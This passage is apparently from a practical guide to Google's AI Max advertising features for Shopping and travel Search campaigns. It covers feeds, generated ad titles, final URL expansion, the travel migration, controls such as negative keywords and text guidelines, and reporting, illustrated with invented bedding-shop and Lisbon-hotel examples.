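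Turning on text customization might help if the shop's website has details that the feed lacks. For example, if the product page describes "breathable cotton percale", the software could use that description to write a suitable title. If the page is as sparse as the feed, the software has no facts to add. The ad might then appear as "Sheet Set 4417 K WHT", which is unlikely to attract someone who wants to sleep cooler, or it might not appear at all.

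With the **full entry**, the ad has a reasonable chance even without AI Max. Google can find "breathable" and "people who sleep hot" in the description, and the shopper might see the sheets under their uploaded title, "Cotton Percale Sheet Set, King, White". The title is decent, but the shopper has to work out that percale is good for hot sleepers.

Text customization could change the uploaded title to "Breathable Cotton Percale Sheets for Hot Sleepers". The picture, price and product page would stay the same. The new title omits the size and color, which hardly matters to this shopper but would matter a great deal to someone searching for "white king sheets". The uploaded title would probably be better for that search, and the software should keep it.

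With final URL expansion on as well, the shop might run a text ad headed "Breathable Bedding for Hot Sleepers" that opens either a page of all its percale and linen bedding or its guide to choosing bedding for warm bedrooms. Either may suit this search better than a product page for one set of sheets, because the shopper asked for the best bedding and presumably wants to compare options. Someone who has already decided on white king-size percale sheets would be better off on the product page.

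### Which controls remain

Retailers keep their usual controls over products and bids. They can sort products into groups, for example by brand or type, and exclude a group or bid more for it. Google's *Shopping ads*, an index of its help pages, also lists negative keywords, several bidding strategies, and a simulator that estimates the effect of different bids. The July screenshots showed brand exclusions, which keep ads from appearing in searches for particular brands.

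Product groups may give the retailer less control once final URL expansion is on. Suppose the bedding shop excludes its pillows because they earn too little to justify advertising. No product ad for a pillow will appear, but a text ad could still lead to a bedding page that shows pillows first. It is also unclear how the shop's separate bids for sheets and duvets would apply to a text ad for a page that sells both. Shops that bid very differently on different products have a good reason to keep final URL expansion off, at least at first.

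Retailers can still change their bidding goals for a sale. Since November 2026, Google's help pages have listed standard Shopping campaigns as eligible for Promotion Mode, which lowers a campaign's target ROAS during a short sale and can add to the daily budget, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Adds Shopping Campaigns To Promotion Mode Eligibility*. If the bedding shop lowered its target from 4 to 3 for a weekend, Google could bid more aggressively, and the shop would accept $3 of sales per dollar spent on ads to sell more sheets.

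Google also offers controls over the wording of ads, which will include AI Brief once it reaches Shopping.

### The first two weeks

Google advises retailers to wait at least two weeks after turning on AI Max before making changes, such as adding instructions about the ads' wording. The software needs time to learn from the results. Google promises "immediate incremental reach" on its activation page, and ads may appear in new searches on the first day, but that day's sales predict later sales poorly.

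The retailer should record a baseline before turning on AI Max. Outrank's *What Does AI Max for Google Shopping Mean for Advertisers?* recommends reviewing conversion value, ROAS, CPA, search terms, product performance and landing pages. It also helps to write down the date of the change and the features chosen. Otherwise, someone who looks at the account in three months may not know why its search terms changed.

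A sale is a bad time to start using AI Max. If the bedding shop turned on AI Max and Promotion Mode in the same week, Promotion Mode's lower ROAS target alone could raise sales and reduce ROAS, so the shop would learn very little about AI Max. Large changes to prices, budgets or the product range can also make the effect of AI Max hard to isolate.

Advertisers can start making adjustments after two weeks, but that is often too soon to judge the results. Outrank reports that Google estimates a typical gain of only about 5 percent in conversions or conversion value. For a campaign that normally gets 40 purchases in two weeks, that would be two extra purchases, and normal variation could easily be larger. Google suggests running Performance Max campaigns for at least six weeks, which is also a more sensible minimum for a small shop testing AI Max.

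The retailer should fix obvious mistakes, such as a false claim or a link to a broken page, the same day rather than wait two weeks. This may cause some disruption to the learning period, which the retailer should accept.

### Common faults

**Sparse attributes** are the hardest fault to notice because the ads don't appear. A shop can look for generated titles in the Product titles report, which Google was testing in August 2026. The report shows each generated title beside the uploaded one. If there are none for the percale sheets, the feed may lack details the software needs. But Google includes only a sample of generated titles, and only after they have appeared often enough, so a slow-selling product may be missing even if its attributes are complete.

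Inconsistent data can cause similar trouble. If the shop lists the material of one percale set as "cotton", another as "percale" and a third as "natural", Google may not recognize that all three suit the same shopper. A shop with thousands of products can first correct the data for those that account for most of its ad spending, then correct the rest by category.

Google can miss errors in generated titles because the data it checks them against may also be wrong. Suppose an employee creates a listing for polyester sheets by copying the cotton percale entry and forgets to change the description. The software could then write "Breathable Cotton Sheets" for them, and the title would match the feed. The shop should correct the feed, and the product page too if it contains the same error, since the software uses both.

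A title can also be accurate but unacceptable to the retailer. TechWyse mentions shops that must follow manufacturers' naming rules or have lawyers review their claims. A bedding brand might require its name at the start of every title, or its lawyers might reject "for hot sleepers" as a promise about how well customers will sleep. The figures in the Product titles report don't show whether a title meets such requirements. In the version Search Engine Roundtable described, they cover clicks and costs but not sales. A retailer that can't accept any variation in certain products' titles shouldn't use AI Max for those products, because retailers can't turn off text customization separately.

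**Clicks sent to category pages** may bring in fewer sales than clicks sent to product pages. Suppose the shop pays $0.80 per click, so 100 clicks cost $80. If three of those 100 people buy the $129 sheets from the product page, sales are $387 and ROAS is about 4.8. If the same 100 people land on a category page and two of them spend an average of $150, sales are $300 and ROAS is 3.75, so the category page is the worse choice despite its larger orders. If three people spent $150 each, ROAS would be about 5.6 and the category page would be the better choice.

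In the shop's landing page report, Google marks the pages its software selected. The shop should open a few of them on a phone, as a customer would, because a page that suits a search now may not suit it later. For example, a "new arrivals" page may show linen sheets in summer but flannel ones in November, which would be useless to a hot sleeper.

If the page is mostly suitable, improving it may be enough. The shop could put its breathable bedding first and remove sold-out items. If the page is wrong for shoppers, Google recommends excluding its URL, because one exclusion can replace dozens of negative keywords. This advice comes from a guide written mainly for AI Max in Search campaigns, so a retailer in the Shopping beta should check whether its campaign offers the same exclusions. If it doesn't, or if the software keeps choosing other unsuitable pages, the shop can turn off final URL expansion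 and keep the generated titles.

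## Moving travel ads into Search campaigns for Travel

Google requires AI Max in Search campaigns for Travel, whereas retailers can leave it off in their Shopping campaigns. Google is also automatically moving older travel campaigns into the new type. It has apparently finished moving campaigns for sellers of tours and activities, and hotels come next.

### The three travel formats

A Search campaign for Travel can run three kinds of ad that draw on a travel feed. The examples use a fictional 40-room hotel that charges €160 a night in Chiado, a central district of Lisbon.

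**Booking links** show a room's price and availability and take the traveler to a page where they can book it. According to Google's *Ad group options for Hotel Ads*, they appear on Google Search and Google Maps when people are getting ready to book a specific hotel. Someone who searches for the Lisbon hotel by name might see its €160 rate and click through to reserve a room.

**Travel promotion ads** are picture ads for particular hotels, tours or events, aimed at people who are still choosing. For hotels, Google shows them with searches about a destination, such as "hotels in New York" or "what to see in Paris". The Lisbon hotel could appear for "hotels in Lisbon" with a photo of its roof terrace. Google suggests the format for newly opened or renovated hotels and for those with rooms to fill.

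**Travel feeds in search ads** add prices and pictures from the feed to text ads. A search for "boutique hotel Lisbon" might bring up a hotel's usual headline and description with a photo and the nightly rate.

The formats overlap a little, since booking links can also compete for travel promotion ad slots if Google predicts they will do well there.

Google says that advertisers who use its full range of travel formats see up to 20 percent more clicks per ad shown. The figure, which doesn't measure bookings, comes from Google's own data for May 2024. That was almost two years before Google announced the new campaigns, so the figure is evidence only about the formats.

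One campaign can now hold all three formats. The campaign has a budget and a feed, and each ad group has its own formats, keywords and selection of feed items. Every format can use the full set of Search bidding options, according to Google's *Search campaigns for travel*. This gives sellers of activities more choice. Their older Travel campaigns could use only Maximize Conversion Value and required a target ROAS, according to Google's *About Travel campaigns for Things to do*.

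### Setting up a campaign

The advertiser first **links its feed** to Google Ads. Hotels keep their feeds in Google's Hotel Center, while sellers of activities and tickets use its Actions Center. The advertiser sends a link request from the Data manager page in Google Ads, and the feed's manager, who may be an outside supplier, accepts it. Magpie, which supplies feeds for tour operators, allows 24 to 48 hours on working days for this step, according to its *Search Campaigns for Travel (AI Max) Setup Guide*.

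Linking also causes Google to automatically add the feed's prices and pictures to the advertiser's existing Search ads, even before anyone builds a new campaign. Advertisers can opt out for a single campaign or the whole account through Google's developer API.

The next step is **turning on AI Max**. The new campaign type has no entry of its own in the campaign menu. Google's *Set up AI Max for Search campaigns* tells advertisers to choose "Sales" as the objective and "Search" as the campaign type, make sure AI Max is on, and pick a feed. Advertisers can add the travel formats to an existing Search campaign in the same way. In *How to Create Search Campaigns for Travel*, Luca Lattanzio of the booking software company CaptainBook lists AI Max as a recommended extra to turn on after publishing the campaign, but Google requires it. Text customization must also stay on for text ads to use the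 feed.

The third step is **choosing formats** for each ad group, and Google's advice seems to have varied. Google's *How AI Max for Search campaigns works* recommends keeping every relevant format enabled in a single ad group. Magpie's summary of Google's beta guidance recommends a single campaign with a separate ad group for each format. Separate ad groups suit an advertiser that wants different keywords for different formats, but the formats share the campaign's budget either way.

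The advertiser then **defines item groups**, which determine which parts of the feed an ad group advertises. The available filters depend on the business.

| Business | Filters for item groups |
|---|---|
| Hotels | Location, hotel class, item ID |
| Things to do | Location, activity rating, item ID |
| Events | Location, participant, venue, item ID |
| Car rentals | Location, item ID |

Google lists no filters for flights, even though its April announcement covered travel advertising in general. A new item joins every group whose filters it meets. If a tour company has an item group for France and adds a wine tasting in Lyon to its feed, the campaign will automatically start advertising the tasting. The Lisbon hotel has only one property, so it can use its whole feed.

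Keywords don't narrow an item group. According to Magpie, adding an exact match keyword doesn't change the traffic from the feed, although the keyword's bid takes priority in the auction. A tour company that wants to advertise only its Lyon tastings has to filter the items, because adding the keyword "Lyon wine tasting" won't stop its other items from showing.

Finally, the advertiser **sets bids**. The bidding screen comes early in the process, but the choice is easier once the formats and items are clear. Magpie says that Google requires automated bidding based on conversions during the beta, but also that manual bids should remain available until general release in the second half of 2026. These are hard to reconcile. Either way, manual bidding is a poor choice because AI Max's search term matching doesn't work with it.

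Lattanzio recommends bidding for conversion value instead of the number of conversions, and waiting for enough data before setting a target ROAS. Bidding for value makes sense for a hotel because a four-night stay is worth far more than a one-night stay.

### Adding text ads to a feed-only campaign

The activity campaigns that Google has migrated still run only travel promotion ads, so their whole budget goes to items in the feed and the advertiser doesn't write any ads. The advertiser can add text ads using the "Text ads" checkbox in the ad group's settings.

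With the box checked, the advertiser must use an item group and write at least one responsive search ad. It supplies up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, which Google combines. Feed items then appear with that ad. The advertiser can edit its headlines in Google Ads, but the titles and pictures in travel promotion ads still come from the feed and can be changed only there.

The new ads also draw on the existing budget. For example, a tour company might spend €100 a day on travel promotion ads and get ten bookings. If it adds text ads and Google's bidding software moves €40 of the budget to them, the text ads might bring in five bookings while the travel promotion ads fall to seven. The campaign gains two bookings at no extra cost. But if three of the text ads' bookings would otherwise have come from a text-ad campaign the company already runs, the same overlap the pool shop risked, the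 company gets one booking fewer overall, though it may have saved some money in the other campaign.

An advertiser can avoid this by keeping text ads and travel formats in separate campaigns, each with its own budget. Google supports this setup but prefers a merged campaign, in which its software can shift money toward whichever format does best. For a company with no text ads, the merged campaign is the simpler way to try them. A company with a successful Search campaign has less to gain and should probably leave the box unchecked until it has reviewed which searches the two campaigns share.

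### Where a click leads

Booking links and travel promotion ads always open the page listed in the feed. Google calls this the "Feed-First" landing page rule, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in June 2026. In a Shopping campaign, by contrast, final URL expansion can send a shopper to a category page or buying guide that isn't in the feed.

Final URL expansion still affects these ads, because Google uses the content of the advertiser's website to work out which searches suit them. Advertisers can include a page to tell Google that its content is relevant, or exclude a page to stop Google from using it to find searches. If a feed item links to an excluded page, travelers who click on the item will still land there, so the advertiser has to edit the feed to change the destination. An advertiser can stop advertising a particular hotel by excluding it from the item group.

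Travel companies therefore avoid the problem retailers have with clicks that lead to an unsuitable category page. But someone still comparing neighborhoods will land on the page for one hotel, even if the company has a guide that would help more. Text ads can still lead to the guide because the feed-first rule doesn't cover them.

The formats also differ in the targeting they accept. Brand terms let an advertiser focus on searches that name particular brands, such as its own hotel chain. They work for text ads and travel promotion ads but not for booking links, which Google targets entirely from the feed. Location of interest reaches people by the place they are searching about. Google says Search campaigns for Travel support it and doesn't name any format as an exception, but it probably has no effect on booking links, since their targeting comes from the feed.

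| | Booking link | Travel promotion ad | Text ad with travel feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical search | The hotel's name | "hotels in Lisbon" | "boutique hotel Lisbon" |
| Page after the click | Listed in the feed | Listed in the feed | Named in the ad or chosen by final URL expansion |
| Keywords | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brand terms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Location of interest | Probably no effect | Yes | Yes |

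*Google’s AI Max Positions Travel Ads for AI Overviews and AI Mode*, an article from the travel news site Skift, argued that travel brands would give up the control that keywords had given them for decades in exchange for access to conversational searches. That objection is reasonable for companies that run tightly controlled text ads. It is weaker for feed-based formats, since travel promotion ads can now use keywords and the older campaigns for those formats gave advertisers less flexibility.

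### A Lisbon hotel and a long search

*The AI Ads Playbook, fresh Travel Index data, and Modern Personas*, a newsletter from the travel marketing agency Propellic, gives an example of a search that keyword campaigns have long failed to catch (Spaulding, 2026). A traveler in Berlin asks Google where to stay in Lisbon for four days, hoping for "good food and walkability".

The hotel's only keyword is the exact match "hotel in Chiado", which doesn't fit the search because the traveler has never heard of Chiado. But the hotel has set Lisbon as its location of interest, and its feed confirms that it is in the city and has a price. The feed probably doesn't mention restaurants or walking, but a blog post on the hotel's website covers twelve places to eat within ten minutes of the front door. AI Max can use the post to connect the hotel with the search.

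Google gives blogs as an example of pages an advertiser might exclude from matching. Excluding them would be a mistake for this hotel, because the post is the best evidence that the hotel suits a traveler who wants good food nearby.

If the hotel's location settings limited its ads to people physically in Portugal, the ads would not reach the traveler in Berlin. Magpie recommends keeping the option that shows ads to people who are in a place or interested in it.

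If the hotel wins its auction, the traveler might see one of two ads. A travel promotion ad would show the roof terrace and open the hotel's page listed in the feed. A text ad might have the headline "Walk to Lisbon's Best Restaurants" and show the €160 rate from the feed, and it could open the blog post instead. A booking link is less likely at this stage because the traveler hasn't picked a hotel. Google's separate eligibility rules determine whether either ad could appear inside an AI answer.

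Suppose the traveler clicks on the travel promotion ad, looks at the rooms and leaves. Two days later they search for the hotel by name, click on its booking link and reserve four nights for €640. If the hotel credits each sale to the last click, the full €640 goes to the booking link, and the travel promotion ad appears to have generated no sales. Automated bidding would then tend to spend less on the ad that introduced the traveler to the hotel.

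Data-driven attribution, which Google now offers for travel formats, divides credit among the clicks that came before a sale. It might assign €200 to the travel promotion ad and €440 to the booking link. Advertisers have to opt in, and a hotel that plans to run several formats should opt in before comparing them. The division is still Google's estimate, and it can't show whether the traveler would have found the hotel without ads.

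### How far the migration has gone

On 8 July, Google followed April's closed beta with an open beta for advertisers selling event tickets and things to do. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Expands Travel Campaigns To Things To Do And Events* noted that availability was still limited and advised advertisers to run a controlled test on a small budget without replacing their existing campaigns. According to Lattanzio, Google planned to start automatically migrating active Travel campaigns on 28 July, which left only 20 days after the announcement for testing.

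In its public notice, Google gave a vaguer date, the third quarter of 2026, and said that new campaigns would mirror the "closest equivalent settings" of the old ones. This has been fairly straightforward for activity sellers. Budgets, bidding and targeting carried over, and the old campaigns' statistics remain available. A Travel campaign for tours in the United States became a Search campaign for Travel with an item group for the United States.

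Hotel campaigns will migrate later, starting in the fourth quarter, according to notices Google posted on dozens of help pages, which Schwartz reported in *Google Hotel Campaigns To Be Migrated To Search Campaigns For Travel* (2026). On 18 November, Schwartz couldn't tell whether the migration had begun. Eight days later, the Brazilian trade publication Hotelier News gave 2027 as the end point in *Google prepara migração de anúncios hoteleiros até 2027* (2026).

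| Older campaign | Automatic migration | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel campaigns for things to do | From 28 July 2026 | Complete, according to Magpie |
| Hotel campaigns | From the fourth quarter of 2026 | Dates vary by account; expected to run until 2027 |
| Performance Max for travel goals | None announced | Continues as a separate product |

Magpie says the migration of Travel campaigns is complete, but Schwartz was still describing it as beginning in mid-November. Magpie is probably more reliable here because it works directly with activity sellers' feeds, while Google's notice had barely changed since August. An activity seller can check whether its old Travel campaign is still active.

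Google added some travel instructions to its general AI Max help pages in June and July, but it did not publish a dedicated set of seven pages until November, more than three months after the first automatic moves. *Google Ads AI Max For Search For Travel Campaigns Help Docs* (Schwartz, 2026) lists pages on setup, reporting, best practices and troubleshooting, along with two on audiences. Hotels can read them before most of their campaigns move.

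### Moving by hand or waiting

Advertisers can create the new campaign themselves before Google does it for them. Lattanzio recommended that activity sellers do this to keep control of their settings, then pause the old campaign, without deleting it, once the new one was running properly. Pausing kept the old statistics and prevented duplicates, since Google migrated only active campaigns.

Adegbola wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google to migrate Travel campaigns to Search campaigns for Travel* that advertisers didn't need to act immediately, though brands that wanted more control might prefer to move early and check performance.

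The question is mostly settled for activity sellers. Waiting seems to have been safe for those who wanted feed-only ads, because they received them. Hotels have more reason to move their ads manually. Google lets advertisers in Hotel campaigns set a maximum price per click and adjust it for the traveler's device, location and length of stay. Automated bidding in a Search campaign has no obvious equivalent for some of those adjustments.

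If the Chiado hotel bids 30 percent less for one-night stays because cleaning takes up much of the income, it shouldn't assume the adjustment will carry over to the new campaign. It could bid for conversion value and report a lower value for short stays, but someone has to set that up. A hotel with such rules should write them down now and build the new campaign in a quiet month. A hotel that already uses automated bidding and has few special settings can reasonably wait for Google to create the new campaign, then compare it with the old one right away.

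The main danger of moving by hand is running both campaigns at full budget. If the hotel spends €50 a day on its old campaign and budgets the same for the new one, it may spend €100 a day while the two compete for the same travelers. A brief overlap on a small budget is enough to check that prices, pages and conversion tracking work.

### Hotels without their own price feed

Some hotels can't wait, because their ads have already stopped. Until 30 September 2026, a hotel could advertise without supplying prices, and Google would show rates from third parties. This suited small hotels that had never set up a Hotel Center account, but it gave hotels no control over the rate shown. For example, Google might have shown €172 for a room that cost €160 on the hotel's own website.

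Google ended the feature after that date. Hotel campaigns that depended on third-party rates stopped running. Performance Max campaigns for travel goals lost their hotel ads, including booking links and travel promotion ads, but continued in Google's other channels, such as Search, Display and YouTube. A hotel using Performance Max might not have noticed the loss, since its campaign was still active and spending money.

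Search Engine Roundtable published *Google Third-Party Rates For Hotel Ads Feature Going Away On Sept. 30* (2026) on 3 July, giving hotels that saw it a little under three months to prepare. To get their hotel ads back, hotels need a direct price feed, either through a company that connects booking systems to Google or through their own Hotel Center account. They must then link the feed and recreate their campaigns with similar bids and budgets. A hotel doing this now should build a Search campaign for Travel, because a new Hotel campaign would soon have to migrate to one.

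The change probably helped larger hotels, which already had feeds and now face fewer competitors in these auctions. It may also have given travelers more accurate prices, since the remaining prices come directly from sellers.

### Reports by format and item

Advertisers that put all their formats in one campaign can see which are working through the "Ad format" column in Google Ads, which separates booking links, travel promotion ads and text ads. The column groups plain text ads with those enhanced by the feed. According to PPC Land, advertisers can tell the two apart by segmenting the figures by "Click type" and looking for "Travel asset".

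The search terms report can also show the formats separately. For the search "hotels in Lisbon", the Chiado hotel might see 60 clicks on its travel promotion ads and 15 on its text ads. A "Source" column shows how Google matched each search, and "AI Max data feed matches" marks the searches matched through the feed. If most of the bookings come from these matches, improving the feed will probably help more than working on keywords.

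Another report, in the Report Editor under "Travel feeds" (or "Event performance" for event sellers), shows impressions, clicks and costs for each hotel, tour or event. A tour company could use it to find a boat trip that gets many clicks but few bookings, then check whether the price is out of date or the trip has sold out. Developers can also group results by user rating through Google's reporting interface to see whether poorly rated tours are using up the budget.

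The items' impression totals may not match the campaign's. Google's *About item reporting for Travel ads* explains that an item receives an impression when a user views it, and one ad may show several items. An ad with three tours could therefore add three item impressions.

Advertisers can also track on their own websites which format brought each click. A short code in the feed's web addresses adds "bl" for a paid booking link, "tpa" for a travel promotion ad or "tfsa" for a text ad with feed content. Clicks on Google's free booking links leave the value blank. This is especially useful for hotels, since those that get many bookings from free links will want to know whether paid links bring in more.

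Google suggests checking search terms and item groups every one to two weeks. This is frequent enough to catch a wrong price or an irrelevant search, but a small hotel needs more time than that to choose between formats.

### Feed faults

Losing the feed does the most damage. If someone deletes the feed selected for a campaign, Google shows an error and pauses the campaign's feed-based ads until the advertiser selects a valid feed. This could easily happen when a hotel changes booking software and its old supplier closes the account. A feed-only campaign would stop completely, while one with text ads would presumably keep running without prices or pictures, which is harder to notice because it still gets clicks.

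A campaign that uses the account's default feed switches automatically when the default changes. If a company adds a feed of vacation apartments and makes it the default, its hotel campaign could start advertising apartments. Selecting a feed for each campaign prevents this, but the company then has to remember to update each campaign before it closes the old feed. Selecting feeds individually is still better for a company with several, while a hotel with only one can safely use the default.

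Smaller faults often come from settings elsewhere in the campaign. If text ads appear without prices, text customization may be off. If automated bidding performs badly from the start, the account may lack a working conversion goal, which leaves the software with no bookings to learn from. When an agency manages several accounts together, some bookings will be missing from the attribution reports unless each account shares its conversion data.

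## Limiting and checking what the system does

Even with an accurate feed, AI Max may match an ad to the wrong search, write something the advertiser isn't allowed to say, or send a click to an unsuitable page. Advertisers can prevent some of these errors with controls and find the rest in reports. Some controls are rules that Google's software enforces, such as a list of banned words. Others are instructions in ordinary language, which an AI model may misinterpret. An advertiser with a legal or contractual duty should use an enforced rule wherever Google offers one.

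### Blocking searches, brands and pages

Advertisers can set **negative keywords** for an ad group, a campaign or the whole account, and Google applies account-level ones to both Search and Shopping ads. They are useful for excluding searches that no page on the site could satisfy. A company that sells expensive business software might block "free" or "DIY". A negative exact match keyword blocks one search, while a phrase or broad match keyword can block a whole category, such as every search containing "free".

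Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* warns against blocking too many search terms. It recommends blocking a term only when it misses the advertiser's goals across all campaigns, and not trying to make every match relevant. Google benefits when more ads compete for each search, so it has an interest in giving this advice. The advice is still reasonable for searches that look odd but might come from buyers. An advertiser has no reason to wait for more data before blocking searches for things it doesn't sell.

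**Brand exclusions** keep ads off searches for listed brands and apply to a whole campaign. **Brand inclusions** direct ads toward chosen brands. An ad group can have its own inclusion list, which replaces the campaign's.

Google gives two main uses for exclusions. A company that already runs an exact match campaign for its own name can exclude that name from its AI Max campaign, so that the AI Max campaign reaches people who weren't already looking for the company. A company that has agreed not to advertise on a competitor's name can exclude it as a "fail-safe". In 2026 Google also added a setting that limits AI Max to searches without brand names, according to PPC Land.

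Advertisers can't add new brand lists to a Search campaign unless AI Max is on, as Search Engine Land's *Google Ads moves brand controls under AI Max in new search campaigns* reported. An advertiser that wants only the lists has to turn on AI Max and then switch off its other features.

**URL exclusions** stop final URL expansion from sending people to particular pages, such as job listings or a login screen. They apply to a whole campaign. An advertiser can exclude a single address or every address containing certain text, such as "/blog/".

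**URL inclusions**, set for each ad group, limit Google to the listed pages and those named in the ads when final URL expansion is off. When it is on, Google may also use any other page it considers relevant. Google ignores all these URL rules if AI Max is off.

### Controlling generated wording

Text guidelines restrict the text that AI Max generates, but not headlines the advertiser wrote. In February, Grover (2026) announced in *We’re expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* that every advertiser could use the beta in Performance Max and in Search campaigns with AI Max. Advertisers set the guidelines for each campaign and must have text customization turned on.

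**Term exclusions**, one of the guidelines' two parts, ban exact words or phrases, up to 25 per campaign. In Google's *How AI Brief unlocks asset optimization at the scale of Search*, Ervin said that Google guarantees to leave these terms out of all generated text. Because the ban is literal, excluding "cheap" won't keep the Japanese word for it out of a Japanese ad. Excluding "$" also won't prevent a headline such as "Shoes for less than $50", according to Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)*.

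**Messaging restrictions** cover ideas and tone, in up to 40 sentences such as "Don't imply our products are discounted." Because a model interprets the meaning, a restriction written in English also applies to German or Dutch ads. Google recommends putting one requirement in each restriction and giving an example of what to avoid. "My ads should bring joy" is too vague to work, and "Mention free shipping whenever possible" fails because the model accepts only firm requirements. An overly broad restriction, such as "Don't include any pricing information," could remove every mention of savings and promotions.

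The bedding shop whose lawyers rejected "for hot sleepers" could use both a term exclusion and a restriction. The exclusion would reliably block "hot sleepers", but the software might still generate "for people who sleep warm". A restriction such as "Never promise that bedding will keep people cool" covers the idea, but the model has to recognize every way of expressing it.

Google's help page for text guidelines covers only Search and Performance Max, but Search Engine Roundtable showed that the Product titles report for AI Max for Shopping includes instructions for retailers to add guidelines in their campaign settings. A report for past dates may still contain titles that break a newly added guideline, but Google says it no longer shows those titles in ads.

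### Legal text and final URL expansion

Before text disclaimers were available, an advertiser that needed fixed legal wording would "pin" it by assigning a headline or description to a set position in the ad. For example, a lender might pin "Loans subject to status" to the first description line of a car loan ad. If final URL expansion chose the lender's page on home improvement loans instead, Google would drop the pinned text because it might not fit the new page. To keep its legal wording, the lender had to turn off final URL expansion and avoid URL inclusions, which cause the same problem, according to Google's *About Final URL expansion in Search*.

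A text disclaimer is separate from the ad's other text, so it stays in the ad whichever landing page the software chooses. The advertiser can write a disclaimer of up to 90 characters and apply it to a whole campaign. Once Google approves the disclaimer, it appears in the first available description space, ahead of any line pinned there.

Google's *About text disclaimers for Search ads* warns that if Google rejects a disclaimer, the ad may run without it, which is a serious gap in the guarantee. A description pinned to the first line can replace the disclaimer, but final URL expansion may drop that too. Google may also cut a disclaimer short in rare cases, such as when a reader uses large type.

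Advertisers can add a disclaimer only after creating the campaign and its ad, so the lender should keep a new campaign paused until Google approves the disclaimer. The lender should also use separate campaigns for loans and savings accounts if they need different wording, because every Search ad in a campaign carries the same disclaimer.

### AI Brief

PPC Land's article on AI Brief described AI Max's earlier controls as mainly defensive, because advertisers used them to tell the software what not to do. AI Brief also lets advertisers explain what they want, through three kinds of guidelines.

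Messaging guidelines can include broad priorities, such as "focus on my fall collection", an example from Google's *AI Brief*. An engine tuner might use matching guidelines to ask for people interested in high-precision tuning, not those who need an oil change. A food company might use audience guidelines to ask that ads highlight its clean ingredients for health-conscious shoppers. Text guidelines can't control searches or audiences.

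WordStream, an advertising software company, recommends giving broad direction in matching guidelines instead of listing words to exclude. A luxury brand might write that it wants to avoid people looking for discounts. If its ads must never appear on searches containing "free", it should also add that word as a negative keyword.

The preview shows sample ads and searches, audiences, and how the software has interpreted the brief. If the bedding shop asks its Search campaign to reach "people interested in percale", the preview might include the search "how to wash percale sheets". Before spending any money, the shop can rewrite the guideline to specify people choosing new bedding. The preview is only a sample, so a good one doesn't guarantee that every later ad or search will be suitable.

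Ervin guaranteed only term exclusions in the interview where he called AI Brief "the ultimate safety guardrail". Google says it will honor the advertiser's other guidance but leave the AI some "wiggle room" to adapt the message. AI Brief is therefore useful for describing a business, but it is unsuitable as the only protection against a forbidden claim. When an advertiser starts using AI Brief, Google moves the advertiser's text guidelines into the messaging section, so the advertiser should check that its term exclusions are still there.

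Google began releasing AI Brief in US English in May 2026, for AI Max in Search campaigns. *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish in September. By early December, Google had not confirmed a launch for Performance Max or AI Max for Shopping.

### Which controls work where

The table shows which controls Google documents for each campaign type. "Unclear" means an advertiser should look for the setting in its own account before relying on it.

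| Control | Where to set it | Search | Shopping | Travel | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative keywords | Account, campaign or ad group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule |
| Brand exclusions | Campaign | Yes | Yes, in beta screenshots | Unclear | Rule |
| Brand inclusions | Campaign or ad group | Yes | Unclear | Text and travel promotion ads | Rule |
| URL exclusions | Campaign | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but can't change feed links | Rule |
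| URL inclusions | Ad group | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but can't change feed links | Closed list only with final URL expansion off |
| Term exclusions | Campaign | Yes | Yes, in beta | Probably text ads only | Rule |
| Messaging restrictions | Campaign | Yes | Yes, in beta | Probably text ads only | Instruction |
| Text disclaimers | Campaign | Yes | Unclear | Probably text ads only | Rule, once approved |
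| AI Brief | Campaign | Yes, in eight languages | Not yet | Unclear | Instruction, apart from term exclusions |

Google documents disclaimers for Search ads, but it is unclear whether they also work in Shopping campaigns, which can show text ads when final URL expansion is on. A retailer that needs legal wording in every text ad should keep final URL expansion off in Shopping until it confirms that disclaimers work there.

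### Responsibility for a false claim

In its help pages, Google makes advertisers responsible for keeping generated text accurate. *About text customization in Search campaigns* tells them to make sure their websites are accurate, lawful and not misleading, and then to monitor the ads. It also says that by turning on the feature, "you instruct Google to help you generate assets", which would make it hard for advertisers to argue that they never asked for the text.

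A help page isn't a contract, though, so who pays for a false claim may depend on the advertising terms the company accepted and the law where the ad appeared. A company should treat every generated claim as its own, and have its lawyers read those terms if a mistake could be expensive.

Website errors can reach an ad just as feed errors can. If the Lisbon hotel stopped serving free breakfast in October but still advertises it on its rooms page, the software could write "Free Breakfast in Chiado". Google says it refreshes generated text within 48 hours of a change to the page, so correcting the page alone could leave the false headline running for two days. The hotel should remove the headline from its ads right away, correct the page, and add "free breakfast" as a term exclusion.

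### The weekly check

After the first two weeks, a weekly check makes sense for a campaign that spends enough to produce new searches every few days. The advertiser can follow the same order each time.

1. **Search terms.** In the search terms report, the "Source" column shows whether a match came from expanding a keyword or from the website's content. Filtering by the "AI Max" match type helps, but it leaves out the searches that Google groups under "Other search terms".
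2. **Generated text.** In the asset report, Google labels the text it wrote "Google AI" in the "Added by" column. Advertisers can remove unsuitable lines one at a time. To remove many at once, they need Google Ads Editor or the developer interface.
3. **Landing pages.** In the landing pages report, the "Selected by" column identifies pages that AI Max chose. Pages with many clicks and few sales deserve attention first.
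4. **The whole path.** "Search terms and landing pages from AI Max", a view within the search terms report, puts each search beside the headline and page that went with it. Advertisers can tick a search or page there and exclude it.

The combined view is often the most useful because a headline and page that look fine separately may not make sense together. Search Engine Land's *AI Max gets new reporting features* noted that this view is valuable for campaigns that use final URL expansion.

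Retailers using AI Max for Shopping have reports on search terms, assets and landing pages too, according to TechWyse.

Clicks in the search terms report won't always add up to the campaign total, because Google leaves rare searches out of its reports to protect people's privacy but still counts their clicks in the total. If a campaign had 500 clicks and the report lists 410, the other 90 probably came from rare searches. Many searches also appear in both the standard report and the combined view, so Google warns advertisers never to add the two together.

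### Correcting an unwanted match

Google's developer guide gives the example of a water filter company whose ads AI Max shows for "pool cleaning services". Suppose the company makes filters for kitchen sinks, pays $1.50 per click, and sees these results after two weeks. The figures are invented.

| Search | Headline | Page | Clicks | Cost | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool cleaning services | Cleaner Water Made Easy | Water quality guide | 46 | $69.00 | 0 |
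| pool cleaning near me | Cleaner Water Made Easy | Water quality guide | 31 | $46.50 | 0 |
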